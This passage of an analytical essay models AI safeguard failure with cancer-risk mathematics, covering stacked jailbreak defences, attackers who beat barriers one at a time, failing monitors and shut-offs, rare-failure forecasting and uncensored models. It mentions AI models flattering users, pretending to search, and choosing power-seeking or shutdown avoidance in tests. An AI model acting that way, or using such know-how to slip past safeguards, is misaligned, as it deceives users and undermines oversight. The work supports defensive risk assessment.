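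The full stack of seven safeguards let through 2 per cent, against 3 per cent for the guard model alone, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The stack also refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 8 per cent for the unprotected model. If it had refused only the requests that at least one safeguard refused on its own, the rate would have been 60 per cent. Some safeguards change what the model sees or how it answers, so together they can cause refusals that none of them causes alone.

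The safeguards ranked differently under a second family of attacks. The guard model let through 3 per cent under the first family and 19 per cent under the second, even though the second used only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Every other safeguard let through less under the second family, as expected with fewer attempts. An operator who had tested with only the first family would have trusted the guard model most, although it let through about six times as much under the second.

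These percentages should not be applied to leading systems. The study covers single messages, not long conversations or agents, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for larger models with commercial safeguards. Llama 2, a second small model from 2023, refuses more readily, and the attacks on it succeeded too rarely to compare pairs. This is a general limit of the method, because safeguards that rarely fail produce few joint failures to measure.

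Two results apply more widely. The distinction between the three quantities is logical, so it applies to a system of any size. Adding up separate tests also underestimated the attacks' success on both models. On Llama 2, attacks on the six safeguards succeeded for 6.3 per cent of requests, while the separate tests predicted 1.3 per cent. This is a good reason to attack the assembled system before relying on a figure calculated from its parts.

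### One mutation against two drugs

A tumour can also overcome several defences at once. Targeted cancer drugs often shrink tumours greatly, but most grow back within months because a few cells were already resistant. Doctors therefore combine drugs, hoping that no cell resists all of them. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (Bozic, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) calculates when this should work.

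Suppose that n₁ possible mutations make a cell resistant only to the first drug, n₂ only to the second, and n₁₂ to both. In a tumour of *M* cells, the expected number of cells that already resist both drugs when treatment starts is approximately

M·n₁·n₂·μ² if no single mutation defeats both drugs, and

M·n₁₂·μ if at least one does,

where μ is the average share of cells that carry any particular mutation. With the growth and mutation rates that Bozic and colleagues used, μ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in a tumour of a billion cells. The table takes 50 resistance mutations for each drug.

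| Treatment | Cells resistant at the start, on average | Chance of eliminating the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 12,700 | practically none |
| Two drugs, no shared mutation | 0.16 | over 99% |
| Two drugs, one shared mutation | 250 | 26% |

A single mutation that confers resistance to both drugs increases the expected number of doubly resistant cells about 1,600 times. Bozic and colleagues applied the model to the measured tumours of 22 patients, most of whom had several, to predict how often hypothetical pairs of drugs would fail. When no mutation conferred resistance to both drugs, the predicted failure rate was between 0.1 and 28 per cent, depending mainly on the total number of tumour cells. With one such mutation, the rate was at least 68 per cent, and close to 100 per cent for most patients.

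The same thing happens with barriers. If one attempt in a million exploits a weakness that all four share, a blind search takes about a million attempts on average instead of 100 million. Making each barrier ten times better without fixing the shared weakness would hardly change that number.

Giving the drugs in sequence also makes treatment less effective. In the model, giving the second drug only after the first had failed never eliminated a tumour of a billion cells, even when no single mutation caused resistance to both drugs. While the first drug was used alone, cells resistant to it multiplied, and some of their descendants became resistant to the second. A developer who adds a new filter only after attackers have beaten the last one makes a similar mistake, because the attackers then face the barriers one at a time.

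Unlike a tumour, a human adversary can plan ahead. When two drugs are given together, a cell that resists only one of them dies like the rest, so selection does not preserve resistance to a single drug. A person who recognises a way past one barrier can write it down and work on the others. Facing all the barriers at once is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a planner with good feedback than to a tumour.

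Stein, Salvioli and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, describe treatment as a game in which the doctor moves first and can anticipate how the cancer will evolve, while the cells can only adapt to what the doctor has already done. AI defenders don't have this advantage over a human attacker or an AI system that can plan, because either can anticipate the next repair or save a newly found weakness until it would do the most harm. But an opponent that plans can also be deterred. Gashi and colleagues point out that an attacker may give up or choose another target if an attack takes more effort.

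### Whether layers help against an intelligent opponent

OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that layered defence can be the wrong choice against an intelligent opponent. Unlike a natural threat, such an opponent can probe each layer and aim at its weakest point, and a capable enough one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, a company can't stop a state's best hackers by installing more ordinary firewalls and virus scanners. OscarD would prefer one highly secure layer.

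Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one may fail, and that they don't choose between many poor barriers and one good one. OscarD replied that they do have to choose, because budgets are limited. Dung and Mai support layers for a different reason. They argue that no known alignment technique is reliable enough alone, so anyone who wants very high safety has little alternative. OscarD partly agrees, since even a strong argument for safety may contain an unnoticed error.

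The search arithmetic supports part of each position. Suppose four barriers each let through one attempt in 100. An attacker who can defeat them one at a time needs 400 attempts on average, the same as for a single barrier that lets through one in 400. A single barrier that lets through one in 10,000 delays that attacker 25 times as long. But if the attacker has to search blindly, the four barriers delay the attacker 10,000 times as long as the one-in-10,000 barrier does.

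OscarD also mentions that a layer can raise the alarm without stopping the attack for good, and this benefit can reverse the comparison. Suppose each blocked attempt has a chance *a* of leading the operator to identify the attacker and shut that person out permanently. An attacker who solves *k* equal barriers one at a time then succeeds with probability

[p / (p + a(1 − p))]^k

| Defence | Average attempts with no alarm | Success if *a* is 1% | Success if *a* is 5% |
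|---|---|---|---|
| Four barriers, each passing 1 in 100 | 400 | 6.4% | 0.08% |
| One barrier passing 1 in 400 | 400 | 20% | 4.8% |
| One barrier passing 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the four weak barriers do better than the single strong one, because an attacker can defeat one barrier with a lucky early guess but would need four in a row to defeat them all. The advantage disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy, where no alarm reaches the defender, or can return under another name. Alarms are also a burden when barriers block many harmless requests, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did.

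Several barriers are of little use against an attacker who can easily get past each one. If an attacker gets past each barrier nine times in ten, four barriers together still let through 66 per cent of first attempts. Leong describes this situation, and tests against weaker attackers can't rule it out. OscarD's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems much more capable than the people and tools that test the barriers. Against today's human attackers, several barriers are worth having if they have different weaknesses, reveal little to the attacker and trigger a quick response.

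### Adding attackers to the hazard

Deliberate attack is a separate route to catastrophe, so its hazard adds to the hazard from accidental failures. If *r* serious attackers start work each year and each succeeds with probability *s* before the defenders stop them, the added hazard is approximately *r* × *s*. With two attackers a year and a limit of 100 attempts each, the added hazard is 3.7 per cent a year if feedback lets the attackers solve the four barriers one at a time, and 0.0002 per cent if it doesn't. The assessor's judgement about feedback therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 18,000, far more than any plausible error in the number of attackers would.

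The formula covers only the time until an adversary first succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. A known hole is therefore a lasting failure of the filter, and if all 1,000 hospitals use the same filter, it fails in all of them at once.

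## Including growth in deployment

The calculations so far kept the number of hospitals, their yearly requests and their barriers' failure rates constant. But AI use is growing, and the effect on the risk depends on what grows. More hospitals may install the agent, the agents may handle more requests, or heavier use may make each agent's barriers fail sooner.

### What a yearly doubling does

Suppose the number of hospitals doubles smoothly every year, starting from 1,000, and each new hospital begins with four working barriers. If *P(t)* is one hospital's chance of catastrophe by age *t*, the expected number of catastrophes by year *T* is

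1,000 · [P(T) + g·∫ exp(gs)·P(T − s) ds], with *s* running from 0 to *T*

where *g* is the growth rate, here ln 2 or 0.693 a year. The first term covers the original hospitals and the integral covers those that join at time *s*. The five-year risk rises from 7.9 to 19 per cent. By then there are 32,000 hospitals, but half of them are less than a year old and have had little time to lose barriers. If all 32,000 had started on the first day, the risk would be 93 per cent.

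The average age of deployments stays low only while growth continues. If growth stopped after five years and the 32,000 hospitals kept their systems running, the expected number of catastrophes would be about eight over the next five years, compared with 0.2 over the first five.

With filters, the age of a hospital makes no difference, so the risk from *n* dangerous requests that each have a chance *p* of getting through is still 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the fleet with four filters starts out receiving 100,000 dangerous requests a year and that rate doubles every year, the growth raises the five-year total from 500,000 to about 4.5 million and the risk from 42 to 99 per cent.

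Heavier use can also make lasting failures more frequent. For example, every change to an agent's permissions could switch off a monitor by mistake, so twice as many changes could disable twice as many monitors. If all four failure rates double every year in a fleet that stays at 1,000 hospitals, a catastrophe within five years is practically certain.

| What doubles each year | Risk within 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
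|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barriers: nothing | 0.015% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Lasting barriers: number of hospitals | 0.018% | 1.9% | 19% |
| Lasting barriers: all four failure rates | 0.065% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| Filters: nothing | 10% | 28% | 42% |
| Filters: number of dangerous requests | 14% | 66% | 99% |

An assessor therefore has to ask whether heavy use makes each barrier fail sooner. The five-year risk is 40 per cent if only one of the four failure rates doubles every year, and 96 per cent if two do.

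### Why doubling use can multiply the hazard by sixteen

If a barrier's failure rate starts at *u* and grows as exp(gt), its accumulated exposure by time *t* is

A(t) = u·[exp(gt) − 1] / g

This replaces *ut* in the earlier formulas. Heavier use works like a faster clock: after three years of yearly doubling, the barriers have had as much exposure as in ten years at the original rate. The hazard for *k* barriers that can fail in any order becomes

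hazard ≈ N·k·u·exp(gt)·A(t)^(k−1)

Once exp(gt) is much larger than 1, *A(t)* is close to u·exp(gt)/g, and the hazard is approximately

N·k·u^k·exp(kgt) / g^(k−1)

It grows as exp(kgt), so each doubling of use multiplies the hazard of a four-barrier route by 2⁴, or sixteen.

The factor of sixteen applies when failures are rare and deployment has been growing for some time. In the hospitals, the hazard rises about 47-fold during the second year, because the fleet started with almost all its barriers intact and is also ageing. The hazard rises 19-fold in the third year and 11-fold in the fourth, because more of the barriers have already failed and cannot fail again.

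If use doubles once, at the end of the fifth year, the hazard doubles immediately, because hospitals with one barrier left now lose it twice as fast. The effect then grows as more hospitals get down to one barrier. The hazard is three times what it would have been without the doubling after one year, and about five times after five years.

Growth can also outpace repair. When the hospitals fix each failure within three months on average, their five-year risk is about 0.005 per cent. If the failure rates double every year and repairs continue at the same speed, the risk rises to roughly 80 per cent. If the hospitals instead halve the average repair time every year, the share of barriers that are down stays constant and the five-year risk is about 0.04 per cent. By the fifth year, however, they would have to find and fix each failure within three days on average.

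As with cancer, rates that rise over time can be mistaken for extra steps. Under Webster's formulas, two barriers whose failure rates rise in proportion to time produce the same cubic rise in hazard as four barriers with constant rates.

### When one barrier gets weaker

A new model may be much better at getting past one particular barrier. Armitage and Doll's predictions about exposures early and late in life came from a formula for this case. They replaced the constant rate of the affected change with a weighted average of its past rates. For step *s* in a fixed sequence of *k*, the rate at time t₀ affects the hazard at time *t* with a weight proportional to

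t₀^(s−1) · (t − t₀)^(k−1−s)

The first factor is there because s − 1 earlier steps must have happened before t₀, and the second because k − 1 − s further steps must happen between t₀ and *t*, leaving only the last one. The formula covers every step except the last, for which only the current rate matters. With seven steps, the first step's rate matters most at birth, the second's at one-fifth of the way through the period, and the third's at two-fifths.

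Armitage and Doll tested this on cancer of the penis, assuming that the first of seven changes can happen only while the foreskin is present. For men circumcised between the ages of 6 and 16, the formula predicts 77 per cent of the risk of uncircumcised men at age 53, and the observed figure was 67 per cent. For men circumcised between 17 and 35, it predicts 98 per cent, and the observed figure was 96 per cent. They thought the close agreement must be largely coincidental, because there were few patients. But the prediction shows that removing the cause of an early step helps little once that step has had years to happen.

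Suppose the hospitals' barriers can fail only in a fixed order: the sandbox, the monitor, the approval rule and then the shut-off. After five years the hospitals switch to a more capable model, which makes one barrier fail three times as often. The table shows how many times higher the hazard is than it would have been with the old model.

| Barrier weakened | At once | One year later | Five years later |
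|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (fails first) | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Monitor | 1.0 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| Approval rule | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.75 |
| Shut-off (fails last) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Any one, if they can fail in any order | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

A weaker sandbox would hardly affect the hazard for the first year, so a year without a catastrophe after the switch would be poor evidence that the new model had done no damage. A weaker shut-off would immediately increase the danger at every hospital that had already lost the other three barriers. If the barriers can fail in any order, the effect is the average of the other four rows.

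The same weights apply to improvements. An operator who needs to lower the hazard quickly should strengthen the last barrier, while a better sandbox mainly protects hospitals whose sandbox still works.

### What to count instead of users

Companies usually report growth in users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds of millions of users and billions of queries a day. Neither figure shows how many actions AI agents take. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, states that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file, running a program or sending something over a network.

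Suppose a pharmacist who used to ask a chatbot ten questions a day now starts one agent run a day with 300 tool calls. The number of users hasn't changed, but the number of actions that could go wrong has risen thirtyfold, so an assessor can't rely on a count of users. To assess filters, they need the number of dangerous requests or actions. For lasting failures, they need the number of deployments, how long each has been running, and how heavily people use it.

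In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly expect one harmful answer a day on average, but they mistake this number for the chance of at least one in a day, which is 63 per cent.

### Forecasting failures too rare to show up in tests

Using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n requires a value for *p*, which a small test can greatly underestimate. If one request in a million gets a harmful answer half the time and all other requests are safe, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. The estimate of *p* would then be zero, but ten million requests would produce about five harmful answers.

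Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which none occur. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a request that it almost always refuses has some small probability *p* of getting a harmful answer. They estimate this probability for every test request and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ is often close to a straight line:

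log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to requests rarer than any in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in requests, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

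To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that four Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence, because this can be computed without sampling thousands of answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were very far off. The misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

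Another test used harmless questions but varied the model's instructions. An answer counted as harmful if the model chose to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, half the error of the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers to them may not predict what it does when it can act freely.

The forecasts assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same source, so they do not cover attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for a model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which were openly available and had up to 32 billion parameters. One possible reason is that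 the riskiest prompts are of a rare kind missing from the small test, so no line drawn through the common prompts can predict them. The line may also bend upwards beyond the range of the test.

Instead of changing the forecasting method, they propose training the model until forecasts from small samples are accurate. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real danger, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

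Angell and colleagues estimate *p* for a single request with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model so that harmful answers are more common, sample from that copy, and correct for the change. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Without any special attack, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times. Ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

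Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, have a new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Across about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

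Simulation works for common faults, but as Williams and colleagues point out, a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance that the failure appears in the simulation is about 10 per cent. In a service with a billion conversations a day, it would happen about a hundred times a day.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in steps. They first find prompts that produce fairly bad behaviour, then search near those for prompts that produce worse behaviour, and multiply the conditional probabilities from each step. But they generate the prompts artificially and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. An assessor can thus cover ordinary use well or measure rare failures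 precisely, but none of these methods yet allows both for a catastrophe.

### Large animals and Peto's paradox

Biologists have long known that growth can be much less dangerous than the multistage model predicts. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto noted that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but do not get vastly more cancer. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) gives the rule that cancer risk should rise in proportion to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan, just as risk in humans rises with the sixth power of age. The rule predicts that humans have about 700 billion times a mouse's risk. This can't be a ratio of real probabilities, but it shows how much better protected human cells must be.

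In these terms, adding hospitals is like adding cells, and heavier use that speeds up every failure is like living longer.

In 2025, researchers disputed whether the paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, compared post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found that larger species get more cancer and concluded that the paradox is false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto never claimed that larger species get no more cancer, only that the increase is far smaller than the number of cells predicts.

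The size of the effect supports the reply. According to *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025), Butler's data show cancer rising from about 2.5 to about 7 per cent of animals as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If the larger animals' cells were no better protected, practically all of them would get cancer. Butler and colleagues' slope for birds and mammals implies about 9 per cent more cancers for each doubling of body mass, whereas Peto's rule predicts 100 per cent more. Both sides accept that large animals have evolved extra protection, so the argument is in large part about what "paradox" should mean. *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (Compton, Boddy and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed the related question of whether groups of animals that split into new species faster get more cancer.

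*Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* describes two possible forms of this protection. Elephants have 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that suppresses tumours. The extra copies are like additional barriers. Large animals also have a slower metabolism, which may cause less damage to each cell. This is like making the existing barriers fail less often.

Size raises the risk when protection stays the same. Lynch notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter ones. The risk also grows when a company sells the same agent with the same barriers to more and more hospitals because, unlike an elephant, the company has no extra protection to offset its size.

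It is less clear whether protection keeps up with fast growth. Butler and colleagues found less cancer in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly than in others of the same size, and took this as a sign of better defences. Compton and colleagues object that the measure also counts ancestors that shrank, and that defences could lag behind rapid growth. The lag is the greater worry for AI. Animals' defences improved because cancer killed the less protected over many generations, but nobody can rely on repeated catastrophes to improve AI safeguards.

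With 32,000 hospitals from the first day instead of 1,000, each barrier would have to last about 122 years on average, rather than 50, to keep the five-year risk at 7.9 per cent. Alternatively, the developer could add two more independent barriers. One would not be enough, because it would offset only about a tenfold increase in hospitals. If each hospital's use instead rose 32-fold and its barriers failed 32 times as often, adding barriers of the same kind would achieve little, because each would have a 96 per cent chance of failing within five years.

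## Including partly failed systems that multiply

When a company sells its AI agent to more hospitals, both sound and faulty deployments multiply. Sometimes only the faulty ones multiply. For example, one hospital might switch off its monitor to make the agent faster, and other hospitals might copy its settings. Each of them then starts with one barrier already failed and can pass the settings on. The counterpart in cancer is clonal expansion, in which cells that have passed some of the stages multiply.

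### Cells that divide, die and change again

Armitage and Doll revised their theory three years after proposing it, because there was no direct experimental evidence that cancer needs more than two stages. *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) suggested that the first change makes a cell multiply slightly faster than its neighbours. That cell's descendants form a growing clone, and cancer starts when any one of them undergoes the second change.

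In their version, every clone grows smoothly at the same rate. Moolgavkar and Venzon (1979) and Moolgavkar and Knudson (1981) instead let changed cells divide and die at random. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Carcinogenesis* (Meza, 2010), the resulting *two-stage clonal expansion model* was the first to fit both the age patterns of most cancers and the results of experiments with carcinogens.

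In this model, each of *X* normal cells undergoes the first change at rate ν. A changed cell divides into two changed cells at rate α, dies or permanently stops dividing at rate β, and produces a malignant cell at rate μ. The early hazard can be derived in four steps.

1. The normal cells produce νX newly changed cells a year.
2. A cell that changed *s* years ago has exp((α − β)s) living descendants on average, counting itself.
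3. Adding these up over all starting times between 0 and *t* gives the average number of changed cells, νX·[exp((α − β)t) − 1] / (α − β).
4. Each of them produces a malignant cell at rate μ, so

hazard ≈ νXμ·[exp((α − β)t) − 1] / (α − β)

At first this is close to νXμt, the ordinary hazard for two stages in a fixed order. Later it rises exponentially.

The approximation uses the average number of changed cells in everybody, while the exact hazard is μ times the average among people who don't yet have a malignant cell. People with unusually large clones tend to get a malignant cell early and leave this group, so the exact hazard falls below the approximation and eventually levels off. If μ is small, Meza's exact formula gives a limit close to νX(1 − β/α), the rate at which clones that will not die out start. Each of these clones almost certainly produces a malignant cell eventually, so the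 long-run hazard depends on how often they start.

Some cancers need further slow changes before the growth begins. Brouwer, Meza and Eisenberg (2017) show in *Parameter estimation for multistage clonal expansion models from cancer incidence data* that the hazard for these cancers rises linearly for a long time after the exponential phase. It would level off only after some 1,000 to 100,000 years.

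### Why most new clones die out

The factor 1 − β/α is the chance that a new clone survives. To see why, let *x* be the chance that the descendants of one changed cell all die out. The cell either dies first, with probability β/(α + β), or divides first, with probability α/(α + β). If it divides, the descendants of both daughter cells must die out:

x = β/(α + β) + [α/(α + β)]·x²

If the division rate α is larger than the death rate β, a clone that starts from one cell dies out with probability x = β/α. In a tissue where changed cells die 90 per cent as often as they divide, nine new clones in ten die out. Clones still grow on average because of the few that survive their early days. A clone of *n* cells dies out with probability (β/α)^n, which in this tissue is only 0.5 per cent for 50 cells.

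Dingli and Pacheco (2011), in *Stochastic dynamics and the evolution of mutations in stem cells*, point out that even a mutation that doubles a cell's reproductive fitness has about a 50 per cent chance of dying out. In paroxysmal nocturnal haemoglobinuria, a rare blood disease, a clone of mutant stem cells produces fragile red blood cells. The disease goes away in 12 to 15 per cent of patients without any treatment aimed at the clone, and their simulations, in which clones die out by chance, predict about 12 per cent. They accept that the immune system may also eliminate some clones.

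Small clones are also less dangerous while they survive. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* describes normal skin and oesophagus in which many cells carry a mutation that can help cause cancer. The clones are small and scattered, so a single cell seldom acquires the combination of mutations needed for cancer.

The model leaves out competition between clones. *Heterogeneity in multistage carcinogenesis and mixture modeling* lists as a standard assumption that cells act independently. But *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports that in mice treated with a carcinogen, competition with the surrounding tissue eliminates most newly formed oesophageal tumours.

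### Two stages that look like six

Armitage and Doll found that two stages with growing clones can produce almost the same curve as six or seven stages without growth. In the symbols used above, with *k* for the growth rate of a clone, their formula is

hazard = νX·{1 − exp[−(μ/k)·(exp(kt) − 1)]}

They fitted it to deaths from cancer of the stomach, intestines, rectum and pancreas between the ages of 25 and 74. The average growth rate was 0.13 a year, so a clone doubles about every five years. The table uses this rate and one of their values for μ/k, 10^−3.5. It compares the result with the fifth power of age, which a model with six stages and no growth would give.

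| Age | Two stages with growing clones | Six stages without growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| 60 | 35 | 32 |
| 70 | 62 | 69 |
| 80 | 66 | 135 |

The two columns are hard to tell apart up to age 70. They differ by age 80, when the two-stage hazard has levelled off, but Armitage and Doll's data could not show this difference. They had left out deaths after age 74 because doctors' diagnoses at those ages were less reliable. They concluded that the death rates are consistent with two stages, but did not claim that two is the right number.

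The growth rate also gave them a new explanation for cancers whose death rates don't rise as a simple power of age. For example, the death rate from cervical cancer rises very little after 60. This could be because the changed cells need hormones to outgrow their neighbours, and so lose some of this advantage at the menopause.

Two stages are probably too few for some cancers. According to Little, the two-stage model fits colon cancer well, but only with mutation rates at least a hundred times lower than is biologically plausible. A model with three mutations fits equally well with more realistic rates.

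### A flaw that spreads among 1,000 deployments

Suppose 1,000 sound AI deployments each suffer a first failure at a rate of 0.02 a year. A flawed deployment then suffers the last failure, which causes a catastrophe, at a rate of 0.0001 a year. New sound deployments replace those that become flawed, so their number stays at 1,000. If the number of flawed copies grows at a net rate *g*, adding up the early hazard over *T* years gives

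expected catastrophes ≈ νXμ·[exp(gT) − 1 − gT] / g²

With *g* equal to 1 a year, existing flawed copies multiply by about 2.7 each year, while first failures keep adding new ones.

| Time | Flawed copies, no growth | Risk so far | Flawed copies, net growth of 1 a year | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 0.10% | 34 | 0.14% |
| 3 years | 60 | 0.9% | 382 | 3.2% |
| 5 years | 100 | 2.5% | 2,948 | 25% |
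| 10 years | 200 | 9.5% | 440,000 | practically certain |

The growth makes little difference to the risk in the first year but multiplies the five-year risk by ten. At the end of the fifth year, the hazard is 29 per cent a year with growth and 1 per cent without.

A flawed system eventually runs out of new users, so its growth can't continue at a constant rate. Tumours also slow down, and Meza describes a common pattern, *Gompertz growth*, in which the growth rate declines exponentially. If the rate starts at 1 a year and halves about every 17 months, each first failure leads to at most 7.4 flawed copies on average. The five-year risk is then 7.3 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

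### Slowing the growth or preventing the first failure

Schöllnberger, Beerenwinkel and colleagues (2010), in *Cell Selection as Driving Force in Lung and Colon Carcinogenesis*, asked whether mutation or growth has more influence on when cancer starts. From the early hazard they derived the time by which half of a population has a first malignant cell:

median time ≈ (1/g)·ln[g²·ln 2 / (νXμ)], where g = α − β

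The growth rate divides the whole expression, but the two mutation rates appear only inside the logarithm, so even a large change in them has a modest effect. Schöllnberger and colleagues concluded that the growth of altered cells is the main driving force in lung and colon cancer, although mutations are still necessary.

The same is true of the 1,000 deployments, provided the flaw has enough time to spread.

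| Change | Risk within 1 year | Risk within 5 years | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 25% | 5.9 years |
| Half as many first failures | 0.07% | 13% | 6.6 years |
| Half the net growth | 0.12% | 6.7% | 9.0 years |

Halving the rate of the last failure has the same effect as halving the rate of the first. Halving the growth of partly failed systems works better only over periods longer than about three years, so an operator who expects to replace the whole system within two years would do better to concentrate on preventing failures.

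Growth doesn't dominate in every cancer. *Multistage carcinogenesis in occupational cholangiocarcinoma* examined bile duct cancer in workers exposed to carcinogens. The best-fitting model had three stages, and clonal expansion had only a minor effect on the workers' risk.

A well-known estimate by Richard Peto doesn't show that the growth of altered cells is a better target than mutation. *Peto's paradox revisited* quotes his 1984 suggestion that slowing the "late" processes of cancer about threefold would prevent 70 per cent of cases. Substances that encourage altered cells to multiply can bring about these late processes. But slowing any single stage of a fixed sequence threefold would prevent about the same share of cases.

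For AI systems, net growth is the rate at which people copy the flawed version minus the rate at which they withdraw it. Suppose each flawed deployment leads to 1.5 new ones a year.

| Average time until withdrawal | Net growth per year | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.5 | 80% |
| 2 years | 1 | 25% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 8 months | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 months | −1 | 0.8% |

Once people withdraw flawed copies faster than they make them, every clone eventually dies out. Some risk remains because first failures still start new clones.

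### When a developer controls every copy

The cancer model's assumptions hold for an AI flaw only if copies inherit the flaw, the flawed version spreads faster than people withdraw it, and each copy has its own chance of the last failure. When a developer runs an AI system on its own computers, a flaw in that system meets the first condition but often not the other two.

When a developer updates the model behind a service, any flaw in the update reaches every customer at once. The developer can also remove the flaw everywhere by going back to the previous version (a *rollback*). On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and it began the rollback three days later.

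In such a case the developer can spread or remove the flaw with a single decision, so the random division and death of cells is a poor model. The risk depends on how many deployments have the flaw and for how long. If an update put the flaw into all 1,000 deployments, the last-failure rate of 0.0001 a year would give a risk of 0.08 per cent over three days and 9.5 per cent over a year. The developer therefore has to notice the flaw quickly. A rollback doesn't remove a flaw that the previous version shares, and it can't undo harm already done.

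The third condition fails if the developer also controls the last barrier, such as a filter that serves every customer. Suppose flawed copies multiply at a net rate of 1 a year as before, but a single filter protects them all and fails at a rate of 0.0001 a year. The chance of any catastrophe within five years is then 0.05 per cent instead of 25 per cent. As with the hospitals' shared monitor, catastrophes become less likely but come in clusters, because an average of about 570 flawed copies are exposed at once when the filter fails.

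### Models built on a flawed base

Products that developers build on a model with public weights can inherit its flaws. Developers often build them by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models. Models in the same family resemble each other more than they resemble other models. The traits that change from one generation to the next include licences, supported languages and documentation. This is good evidence that models have lineages, but safety flaws may not pass down in the same way as licences. Further training can weaken an inherited flaw, remove it or add a new one.

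Some lineages are several generations long. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models made by supervised fine-tuning account for 21 per cent of downloads, and models changed two or more times account for 7 per cent. Withdrawing a base model stops people from building new models on the withdrawn copy, but its existing descendants remain in use. The maker of each descendant would have to learn of the flaw and repair it separately.

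The number of models descended from a flawed base model measures the base model's popularity, not an advantage of the flaw. If sound and flawed base models attract developers equally, the flaw spreads no faster than AI use in general. It behaves more like a clone of mutated cells if people choose the model because it lacks the safeguard. They have a reason to do so when safeguards often block harmless requests, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack did.

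### Released weights without their safeguards

The closest match to clonal expansion is the spread of *uncensored* models, open models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed. Their makers advertise that this barrier is missing, anyone can copy the files, and each copy can run on a separate computer beyond the developer's control.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use these models, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number created each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, a growth rate of about 1.6 a year, or a doubling about every five months.

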